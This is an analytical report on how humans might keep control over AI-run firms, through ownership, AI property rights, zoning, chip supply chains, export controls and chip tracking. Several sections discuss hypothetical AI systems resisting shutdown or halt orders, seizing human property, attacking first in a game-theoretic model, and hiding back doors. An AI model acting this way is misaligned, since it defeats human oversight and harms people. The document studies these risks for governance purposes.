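Critch's account does show how owners could lose their competence while keeping their rights. Directors who haven't discussed the business in five years can still order it to halt, because their residual control rights cover every decision that the contracts leave open. But they no longer know what those decisions are. They may not know which parts of the business they could safely keep running, or which hospital buys its oxygen from a subsidiary they have never heard of.

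### How fast would owners who spend fall behind?

Competition might also shrink owners' share of wealth, because people have to spend some of their income to live, and a firm or fund that reinvests everything will outgrow them. Christiano thought this effect too weak to matter, and gave the example of someone who saves 95 percent of their income while everyone else saves 99 percent.

The same calculation works for people who save more or less than that. If everyone earns the same return on capital, wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved. When the wealth of people who save 99 percent has grown by a factor of 10,000, the wealth of someone who saves a fraction *s* has grown by a factor of 10,000 to the power *s*/0.99. Dividing that factor by 10,000 gives the fraction of their original share that they still have.

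| Fraction saved | Growth in your wealth | Your share, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 11,000-fold | 1.10 |
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 1.00 |
| 95% | about 6,900-fold | 0.69 |
| 90% | about 4,300-fold | 0.43 |
| 50% | about 105-fold | 0.01 |

If you save 95 percent, you keep 69 percent of your share and become nearly 7,000 times richer, which supports Christiano's conclusion. The top row describes a memberless company that never pays a dividend. Over the whole period, it gains only a tenth relative to those who save 99 percent, so thrift alone would not let such companies take over.

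In the bottom row, someone who saves half of their income becomes about a hundred times richer, but their share of the world's wealth falls to a hundredth of what it was. Many people today save far less. Someone who saves 20 percent would become only about six times richer, and their share would fall to less than a thousandth of what it was. Taxes could offset this. Christiano noted that they usually move much more than this from high savers to low savers, and that war has typically redistributed property faster than saving has.

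Earning lower returns than everyone else would shrink your share more than saving less would. If you saved 99 percent like everyone else but earned a return one-tenth lower, you would end up with about 40 percent of your original share, a bigger loss than in Christiano's example.

These figures all measure wealth, not control over companies. Someone who keeps 69% of their share of the world's wealth may hold all of it in assets that carry no vote, or in companies whose managers no longer consult shareholders.

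### What happened to the landowners

Millidge doubts that human owners would earn the average return, citing the European landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and dominated politics. The new industries needed enormous investment in canals, railways and factories, so landowners should have done very well. Yet within one or two centuries they had become minor figures or lost their position, and in many countries this happened peacefully.

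He gives several reasons. The most profitable capital shifted from farmland to factories, and much of the growth went to newcomers in industries where landowners had nothing invested. Diversifying is harder than it sounds, because index funds today track established companies and miss most startups. Landowners also couldn't tell what a site was worth to a factory owner, so they charged too little and the factory owner kept the difference.

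Even if newcomers capture only 1 percent of the value in each economic generation, the original owners' share falls to half after 69 generations. Millidge thinks incumbents keep less than half of new value. If they kept exactly half, their share would fall below 1 percent after seven generations.

Several readers thought the example supported the opposite conclusion, because the heirs of the nobility are still very rich on average. Another reader replied that we notice only the families who stayed rich, and asked what had happened to the French royals and the Qing dynasty. A third pointed out that eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles, about 2 percent of its people, so the few hundred titled families of Britain are a poor sample. Nobody had figures for what became of the typical landowning family, and one reader said the argument needed them.

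The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because owners can keep their income after losing control. An earl's great-great-grandson may live very comfortably on his rents and have no say in how anyone runs a steelworks. Millidge himself expects people in an AI economy to live far better than they do now while their share of it dwindles. The heir is a discouraging example for anyone hoping to use ownership to restrain AI-run firms.

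The comparison is also weaker because the industrialists who overtook the landowners could own property, which AI systems can't do under present law. Whatever today's owners lose therefore goes to other humans, unless memberless companies become common or the law changes. One reader observed that if alignment works, human owners would resemble aristocrats whose factory managers and workers were wholly devoted to enriching them, an advantage no aristocrat ever had.

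Millidge's last reason applies even without a leak. Managers know far more about a company than its investors do and care about it more, so investors can usually prevent only the worst abuses. He expects that gap to widen when the managers are AI systems that work faster than anyone can follow. He thinks people could lose practical control long before they lose their majority of shares.

### Shares that carry no command

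Investors can already own part of a company without being able to give it orders, and many choose to. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest share sale in history, raising $81.3 billion. The shares opened 34 percent above the offer price, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), even though the people who bought them have almost no say in the company.

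Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how the company divides votes among its classes of shares. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. An LLC owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters and no right to profits. A single Class T share lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the outcome, elect a majority of the board. Business partners such as Amazon and Google hold most of a further class, which has the same economic rights as Class A but normally no vote.

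Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that public shareholders generally can't affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". Someone who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9 percent of the votes. The public's votes become decisive if most of the founders can't agree, because the Class F share then follows the split among Class A holders. The founders could give away 98 percent of their shares and keep their say. Anthropic's version is elaborate, but 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 also had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years.

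Anthropic isn't an AI-run firm, and its arrangement has moved command from many humans to a few. That could make it easier to stop, because seven founders and a handful of trustees can meet in one room, unlike the scattered shareholders of the large companies Berle and Means described. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company, that together with the employees they can overrule the trust, and that the trust takes over once enough founders have left. The public shareholders couldn't prevent these people from halting the business or from continuing it.

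The more worrying possibility is that software could control the deciding vote, because the holder of the controlling share is an LLC, a kind of company that Bayern thinks can run without members. Anthropic has guarded against this by having the Class F share lapse once the LLC has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. But another company could omit such a clause from its charter and give the deciding vote to an LLC that software controls. Millions of people would then own the company's profits without being able to give it orders.

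Trammell and Ho consider giving owners more control than any share gives them today. Each citizen would own some machinery, fitted with a device that lets its owner direct it, shut it down or destroy it. They admit that this may sound cartoonish and that building destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure would carry immense risks. Still, an owner with such a switch wouldn't need a manager, bank or court to cooperate. People could switch off their machines the way workers withhold their labour in a strike, but one person acting alone would mostly lose income, so the switches would have to be common before they gave anyone much power. Trammell and Ho think a state might get them installed more cheaply, or at least sooner, than millions of small shareholders could by asking for them.

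## Rely on AI-run firms to respect human property

An owner's orders work only if others recognise their ownership. If AI systems run the bank, the cloud provider and much of the court's paperwork, the retired couple can close their freight broker only if those systems recognise their title. Today, a firm that ignored their title would lose workers and customers, or face the police. In a fully automated economy, people may have no labour to withhold and not enough force to match the machines.

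### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AI systems would honour human title out of self-interest, provided the law let them own property as well. His argument has four steps:

1. AI systems with lasting goals get the right to earn wages and own things. A system that wants paperclips can then work, invest and buy paperclips.
2. Their property is worth something only while others respect it, so they rely on a general rule that property is secure.
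3. If some of them took everything humans own, the rest would expect to be next. They would work and invest less, and there would be less to buy.
4. That loss would exceed the gain, so AI systems leave human title alone, even if humans do nothing but collect rent and dividends.

Assadi compares this with Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could strip Alaskans of their rights by constitutional amendment and would easily win a war over it. He thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards.

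His evidence that such distrust is ruinous comes from Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks were taking property from the people who ran the factories and grew the crops. Seizing property from people who produce nothing might do far less damage.

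The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that AI systems could separate owners who still do useful work from owners who don't, so a useful system would have little reason to fear losing its own property. Assadi replied that useful systems don't stay useful. The weakest AI systems would see humans lose everything for being useless, and would know that better models will one day make them useless too, while they still have savings. A rule that only workers may own things would therefore hurt them, along with any other owner who expects to stop working.

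This reply assumes that AI keeps improving. Filan asked about systems so good that nothing would ever replace them. Assadi thought that even these systems might leave human property alone, because the weaker systems they employ could refuse to work for the same wages. Filan answered that the strongest systems could take over the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi said that a threatened system might wreck its own hardware first, but both agreed that nobody knows how easy that would be.

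Assadi's argument also requires that no single AI system dominates, because a system that could do everything for itself wouldn't need anyone's trust. He therefore relies on AI improving gradually, and puts the chance of a runaway burst of self-improvement at 5 to 10 percent. AI systems must also lose more than they gain by switching to a different rule, such as "property for AIs only". He puts the risk of a catastrophe such as extinction at roughly 5 to 10 percent even if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

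Critch's production web meets the condition about dominance, since it consists of many competing firms. But his version 1a ends with the companies using up the oxygen that people need to breathe. Respect for property would not prevent this, because nobody owns the air.

### Trade instead of war

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein make a similar proposal but defend it differently. They would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. They argue that the profits from trading with people would keep the peace, whereas Assadi's argument is meant to work even if people have nothing to sell.

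Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players in a game. Each can attack the other or leave it alone, and a human attack includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. The payoffs below are their illustrative numbers.

| What the two sides do | Payoffs without AI rights | Payoffs with AI rights |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only humans attack | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
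| Only AIs attack | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each |

Without rights, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, a side gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If the other side holds back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back.

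Giving AIs rights changes only the bottom row of the table. Once courts enforce contracts, an AI can design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and each trade earns each side 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. Peace still isn't certain, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Each side has to believe that the other intends to trade, and Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would help convince the AIs that humans do.

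The model counts a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Without that assumption, trade might never be worth more than attacking, however many trades there were. If each trade were worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series would add up to only 3,000, less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein are therefore too optimistic in saying that dropping the assumption would generally just mean that more trades were needed. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, trade would have to bring each side 250 a year to match the 5,000. That is a twelfth of the 3,000 each side would have if the two ignored each other.

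People would need something valuable to sell, and Salib and Goldstein think they might have it for a long time, even if AI did every job better. Their example is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it in an hour. An AI short of chips might likewise hire people to maintain its servers, since people can live without chips. If it were short of energy, which people need to survive, it would do better to seize the power supply and, in the article's words, "let humans starve in the dark".

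Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails once human labour is worthless. Their evidence from human conflicts has the same limit. For example, there is less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded, but each group there had something the other wanted. If people can neither offer useful labour nor use force, only arguments like Assadi's are left.

### Humans as retirees

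In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly care whether the locals are law-abiding enough to respect their property. They don't need the locals to share their tastes. Hanson hopes AI systems will use the same law among themselves as they use with people, so that abandoning it would harm them.

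*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that sharing values would in principle be far better than trading. You gain a lot by trading with the world economy, but you would gain much more if everyone in it wanted above all to please you. That is true, but people need Hanson's protection only if nobody manages to build an AI that shares their values. A bigger weakness in Hanson's argument is that his retirees would have no embassy to call and no country to go home to if the law turned against them, whereas a foreign pensioner in Portugal has both.

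### Losing property lawfully

People could also lose their property without anyone breaking the law. If a legislature taxed every plot of land at nearly the full amount its most productive user could earn from it, a robot factory could pay, but the couple in the bungalow next door couldn't. They couldn't sell their land for much either, because the tax would take almost all of what a buyer could earn from it. A tax on matter or energy could make other property unaffordable to keep in the same way.

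An ordinary property tax is less dangerous. If AI-run firms bid up the price of the couple's plot to $30 million, a 1 percent tax would cost $300,000 a year and probably force them to sell, but they would receive $30 million from the sale.

Assadi's Alaska example does cover lawful taking, since a constitutional amendment is lawful. But it singles out one group, which warns every other group that it could be next, and a land tax on all owners alike would not do that. AI-run firms would resist such a tax if they had invested heavily in land, and might welcome it if most of their wealth were in chips.

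Salib and Goldstein discuss the reverse case, in which human governments tax AI systems so heavily that their rights become worthless. They point out that few governments do this to immigrants or foreign companies, even though neither can vote in many elections, because it would destroy the gains from dealing with them. That incentive protects only people who still contribute something. The rest would have to rely on electing the legislature that writes the tax law. They could keep that power under either proposal, since neither requires giving AI systems the vote.

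### Could AI systems agree to leave humans out?

Assadi doubts that AI systems could agree on a rule of "property for AIs only", under which no AI system, however outdated, would have to fear being the next to lose its property. Even fully rational parties can fail to reach a deal when they can't verify each other's strength or bind their future selves. AI systems might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce their deal, but one of them could hide a back door in it. Assadi also sees no reason for alliances to divide AIs from humans when they could include both, unless people create that division themselves by denying rights to all AIs.

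Assadi adds that the less sophisticated party is often safe. Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though he probably couldn't understand its corporate structure. But the ice cream seller is protected by a state that is stronger than Amazon, and it is uncertain whether people would have a comparable protector against AI systems.

Filan asked why people still eat pigs if, by Assadi's reasoning, they might worry about the example this sets for future AIs. Assadi replied that pigs don't spare others in return, and that most people have never thought about AI overtaking them, whereas AI systems will know that better AI systems are coming.

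This is a fair distinction, but human groups have maintained rules that exclude others for a very long time. For about two centuries, enslaved people in the American South could not legally own anything, and excluding them didn't make the planters' titles to their land less secure.

### What conquerors took

Assadi argues that conquerors usually don't take everything, although many owners in history have lost all they had to a stronger group. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. The Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn the country into pasture, but decided to tax them instead. Assadi's clearest exception is Tasmania, where British settlers killed many of the inhabitants in the nineteenth century and removed the survivors to a penal colony. He attributes this to an enormous gap in technology and the lack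 of a shared legal system. He expects AI systems, by contrast, to develop inside human law.

Most of these examples suggest that conquerors spare people who are useful to them. Assadi himself says that the Spanish kept the Aztec royals to make Mexico easier to run, and the Mongols wanted taxpayers. Neither reason would protect people who have nothing to offer.

The fate of the Cherokees is harder for Assadi to explain. They had adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one, and they had treaties with the United States. President Andrew Jackson's government took their land anyway. Assadi calls this irrational because it gave other tribes good reason not to trust American offers, which made later wars worse. But those tribes were also outsiders. His argument holds only if insiders begin to fear for their own property, and white farmers in Ohio kept investing after the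 Cherokees lost their land in Georgia.

Taking part of what people own may be rational even by Assadi's standards. He thinks Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy of half-forced sales made economic sense, and it would have taken perhaps nine-tenths of the tribes' land. Owners can also lose their position without theft, as Europe's landed aristocracy did.

Filan raised the danger of a chain reaction, in which one theft makes the next more likely. He imagined each AI system having a 0.5 percent chance of taking human property. With 200 systems acting independently, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. Assadi agreed this was somewhat concerning, but thought the other systems might police the thief to protect the rule they all rely on.

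### The price of giving AI systems property

If AI systems own property, they have more reason to respect people's property rights, but their own property is harder to take away, which makes AI-run firms harder to halt. An AI system that can sue can challenge a seizure in court and might claim compensation. Salib and Goldstein say that AI systems would need due process, at least in disputes over contracts, property and harm. Assadi expects AI systems to own most property eventually, whatever people do. If they also own a firm's shares, no human owner can order it to close.

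A mass seizure would also weaken the rule that protects human property. If AI systems follow that rule because they want their own property to be safe, a government that confiscates everything they own removes their reason to follow it. In Salib and Goldstein's model, a general shutdown counts as an attack, and an AI that expects one does better by attacking first.

AI systems that own shares need managers to obey shareholders, so a manager that ignored a human owner's order to close a single firm would set a precedent that threatens the AI shareholders' control too. Assadi's reasoning gives some reason to expect that the couple could close their freight broker, but very little to expect that AI-run firms would obey an order halting all of them at once, because AI owners would lose their businesses by complying.

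In return, governments would gain milder ways to control AI systems. Salib and Goldstein argue that threats can't deter an AI that already expects people to switch it off. An AI with money and contracts has something to lose, so a court could fine it or bar it from certain deals. The law could also forbid it from improving its own abilities without human oversight and require it to keep records of how it uses computing power.

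Giving AI systems property rights might also slow the growth of AI-run firms, because a company has little reason to pay for training a system that can demand its own wages. Filan had earlier asked Salib whether the idea was secretly a proposal to pause AI. When Filan asked why people would still build such systems, Assadi answered that companies would build ones that chose to hand over most of their earnings, which would give developers a stronger commercial reason to solve alignment. If alignment proved hard, the plan would act as a pause.

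### Companies that AI systems run and people own

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that AI systems would run but people would own. It could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued, but it would have to disclose its human owners when it registered. The owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI systems. The law would not treat anything done without the certificate as the company's act, and businesses would have to check an AI's credentials before dealing with it.

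The A-corp is mainly meant to identify, for legal purposes, which AI did what, but it would also help someone trying to stop a firm. Every registered A-corp would have a human owner, unlike the memberless companies that Bayern describes. Arbel and colleagues note that this owner could take all the assets as dividends and wind the company up. A government could also use the register to find AI-run firms and cut them off from law-abiding customers, but losing those customers might not matter to firms that traded only with one another.

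One objection to the proposal is that successful A-corps would grow until AI systems controlled much of the economy, hastening gradual disempowerment. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, there is a good chance that the profits of automation will go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. People would still have the vote, so they could ban AI from critical sectors or let only A-corps with a record of good behaviour grow. The law could also provide for confiscating a misaligned A-corp's assets and dissolving it.

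This is a good answer to the worry about inequality but a weaker one to the worry about control, because every remedy needs a government that can still act against firms it depends on for taxes and services. People who fear gradual disempowerment expect governments to lose that ability.

The Idaho and Utah statutes against AI personhood would block the proposals of Assadi and of Salib and Goldstein. An A-corp might avoid the statutes in the same way as Bayern's memberless companies. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise decentralized autonomous organizations as legal entities, and Arbel and colleagues think A-corps would be only a modest conceptual step beyond those two states' laws.

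Laws like Idaho's and Utah's keep seizure simpler because an AI can't legally own a data center, so officers deal only with a human or corporate owner. But if Salib and Goldstein are right, these laws also leave a capable, misaligned AI with nothing to lose by resisting.

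## Refuse land, permits and new chips

An AI-run firm that ignores its owners still needs land for its data centers and has to buy or rent its chips. Governments can deny it land and chips without its cooperation. But this only limits the firm's growth, and its existing data centers keep running.

### Zoning, permits and moratoria

American towns and counties control building mainly through zoning, permits and moratoria. A zoning ordinance divides land into districts and lists what people may build in each. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, describes how the city council of Harwood rezoned 320 acres of farmland for light industry in September 2025, where a Texas company, Applied Digital, wanted to build a multibillion-dollar data center. Without the rezoning, the company could not have built there even if it owned all the land. A permit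 approves one project, such as a building or a set of backup generators. A moratorium temporarily stops approvals for a certain kind of project, usually while officials write new rules.

Private landowners can also refuse to sell, but a company needs only one willing seller. In version 1d of Critch's story, an automated organisation gets around the landowners by buying the real estate companies. Zoning would still have restricted how it used the land, because zoning rules apply whoever the owner is.

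On 3 November 2026, American voters decided dozens of local measures on data centers, and the industry won only one. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), while *Fortune* counted 45, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). The exception was Harwood, where 325 people voted against stricter reviews of large projects and 105 voted for them. That vote is weak evidence of support for data centers, because the measure also covered other large developments, the mayor opposed it as too expensive for a small city, and it would not have affected Applied Digital's project.

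The other measures varied a lot in strength. Greenwood lists five full bans, in California, Florida and Ohio, and twelve partial bans, in Kansas, Maine and Ohio. Voters in Maine approved three six-month moratoria, while two measures in Illinois only recorded opposition. Some places now require a public vote on any project that would use more than a set amount of land, electricity or water.

A town's ban on data centers keeps new ones out of that town. It normally doesn't affect existing ones, because American zoning law usually lets a lawful use continue after the rules change. A developer who has a permit and has started building can often finish. The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so even after forty bans a company would have many other places to try. A national moratorium would be much harder to avoid, though the company could still build abroad.

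A company can grow without new land by replacing its chips. Nvidia's B200 chip, from 2024, does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A company that replaced its A100s with B200s could roughly triple the computing in a building without using more electricity. To prevent that, somebody has to refuse it new chips as well as land.

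The voters' reasons for opposing data centres also limit how far anyone can rely on their opposition. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that people worried about energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI. A company that lowered its neighbours' bills might win the next vote even if nobody could control it. Critch's automated organisations win over homeowners in a similar way, with free houses and cars.

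### Where the chips come from

Chips are easier to control than land because so few companies can make them. American companies design most AI chips, and Nvidia's chips accounted for over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. But Nvidia, like Google, Amazon and AMD, relies on a few suppliers to build its chips, and most of those suppliers are outside the United States.

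| Step | What it does | Who supplies it | Home of the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Prints the finest patterns onto silicon | ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | Turns silicon wafers into processors | TSMC, with about 90 percent of advanced production | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | Feeds data to the processor quickly | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it | South Korea (the first two), United States |
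| Advanced packaging | Joins processor and memory into one chip | TSMC, for the leading AI chips | Taiwan |

Taiwan or the Netherlands could cut off the supply of new leading chips without anyone else's agreement. In Christiano's story, a country that stops alone falls behind its rivals, but if Taiwan closed TSMC's plants, nearly every country would lose its main source of AI chips at the same time. The main exception is China, where Huawei, which accounted for roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025, has a separate supply chain.

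Halting a later step of chip production would end deliveries sooner. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes a processor roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it roughly 8 weeks before. An order to stop packaging would therefore end deliveries after about two months, apart from chips in stock, and an order to stop fabrication would end them after about four. If ASML only stopped selling machines, deliveries would continue for far longer, because factories would keep making chips with the machines they already have.

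Stopping packaging would also disrupt other products the least. In 2025 the four largest designers used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor production. The rest of the processors went into phones, computers and other products. Closing the packaging lines would therefore affect little besides AI, while closing the fabrication plants would also deprive people of those products. Closing the lines might make phones and game consoles cheaper, since demand for AI chips pushed up the price of memory in 2025.

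A halt would still be very damaging for the governments in the table. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are Asia's three most valuable companies, excluding state-owned firms, according to Epoch AI. Taiwan and South Korea would be severely harming their own biggest businesses for everyone else's benefit. Taiwan's control over chip production may also weaken over time, because TSMC is investing in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

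Nobody can limit such a halt to AI-run firms either. The same chip can run a freight broker or analyze X-rays, so a hospital waiting for more computing power would lose out too.

### What export controls do

Governments already restrict AI chips, but mostly to decide which countries get them. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, then partly loosened them later that year. As of late 2026, it allows sales of the H200, a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, case by case.

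Export controls do little to reduce the world's supply of chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects demand to exceed supply through 2027, according to IFP, an American think tank. Officials must refuse a licence if a Chinese order would divert chips from American buyers. When they refuse a licence, Nvidia can sell the chips to another customer. The controls also don't apply to sales within the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

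Smuggling weakens the controls further. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought into China as much computing capacity as 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Trade records also suggest smuggling. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

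Smuggling would be much less of a problem for a halt at the factory, because smugglers can only move chips that have already been made. Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, three times the median estimate of the total smuggled into China through 2025.

In early December 2026, Congress was close to writing stricter controls into law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that leaders of both houses had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, and that the last lawmaker whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. None of the three was law yet:

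- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also covers Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in data centers abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips that companies ship abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

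The rule on renting addresses a gap that also applies to AI-run firms. If Nvidia refuses to sell chips to a firm, the firm can still rent computing from a cloud provider, so the refusal works only if cloud providers refuse the firm too.

The MATCH Act's rule on servicing could slow factories that already have their machines. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, so a manufacturer could gradually stop a plant by withdrawing its engineers, without any police involvement. But negotiators softened the rule, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than being banned outright from doing so.

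Beijing has denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China might find a halt that applied to every country easier to accept, because its rivals would stop growing too. But American officials have used chips as a weapon against China for four years, which would make such an offer harder to believe.

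### Finding out where the chips are

To enforce any limit on chips, a government has to know where the chips are. The Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department choose the method, which could be inspections, written statements from companies or signals from the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes signals as the toughest option. In a common design, a computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several computers in different cities can narrow the chip's location to a country, but not to a building.

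Nvidia's latest software requirement makes it hard to argue that chips can't be tracked. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could meet them, though they never put this in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American audits.

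The inspections may be weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. An operator who knew the date could move the chips out beforehand. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year to start requiring any security mechanism.

The act would cover only chips that go abroad. A full registry would record the owner and location of every advanced chip, including those used domestically. Sastry, Heim and colleagues proposed an international registry in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). New chips would be easy to register because TSMC makes almost all of them. Registering existing chips would be harder, since the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025,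 and a government would have to trace them or persuade their owners to declare them.

Another proposal would move the chips into a limited number of sites under constant monitoring. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would do this with all but the smallest clusters. The government in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* similarly centralises compute. Inspectors would have far fewer places to watch, but anyone who gained control of those sites would control most of the world's AI. None of the three bills before Congress would register chips inside the United States or gather them anywhere.

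### How much a halt would leave running

If every maker stopped selling AI chips tomorrow, about 60 percent of installed compute would be chips sold in the past year, assuming steady sales growth and that nearly all the chips still work. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At a steady 2.5-fold, if the past year's sales count as 1, the year before brought 0.4, the year before that 0.16, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. The past year's share is therefore 1 / 1.67, or 60 percent.

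Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that describes all installed chips, about 62 percent of the capacity is less than a year old.

A halt would prevent much of the growth in compute, but it would not remove any existing chips. After one year, the world would have two-fifths of the compute it would otherwise have had, and after two years about a sixth.

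Chips wear out slowly. If 5 percent of the remaining chips fail each year, half are left after about 13.5 years, or about 6.6 years if 10 percent fail. Both rates are assumptions, and real chips may fail faster as they age. Operators could also make their chips last longer by running them less hard or by repairing machines with parts from broken ones.

Companies today stop using chips for their most advanced work sooner than that. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. But companies switch because better chips come out, so in a halt they would probably keep using the old chips until they broke.

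### Better software on the same chips

The firms would also learn to do more with the chips they had. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, training a model to a given level of ability, measured on a scale that combines many benchmarks, takes about a sixth as much computation as it did a year earlier. The estimate doesn't measure how much less computation a finished model needs to run, or how many more freight loads a data center could handle.

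Multiplying the sixfold gain by the number of working chips gives a rough measure of how much training the world could do compared with the day of the halt.

| Years after the halt | Chips still working, if 10 percent fail a year | Effective training compute with the halt | Effective training compute without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5.4 times | 15 times |
| 2 | 81% | 29 times | 225 times |
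| 3 | 73% | 157 times | 3,375 times |

On these figures, the halt would slow growth from nearly four doublings a year to about two and a half. That is a large reduction, but AI systems would still improve quickly.

The table probably overstates progress during a halt. Ho and colleagues' estimate comes from a period when compute was growing fast, and researchers use much of that compute to test new methods. With a fixed number of chips, they could run fewer experiments, and each experiment would take capacity away from paying customers. But even much slower progress would matter. An efficiency gain of 11 percent a year would make up for losing 10 percent of the chips.

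Gains in running models depend more on new hardware. Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when compute grew 2.6-fold. Much of the difference came from newer chips better suited to this work, and a halt to new chips would end that part of the growth.

A government that wanted to stop AI-run firms from becoming more capable would therefore also have to restrict software research. That is much harder to police, because a better training method can spread in a short document and doesn't depend on a factory in Taiwan.

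### Firms that make their own chips

Refusing to sell chips to AI-run firms stops working once they can make their own, but they would need a lot of expensive equipment to do so. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*. A new factory costs $10 billion to $20 billion, 70 to 80 percent of which goes to the machines, and a single machine can cost nearly $400 million.

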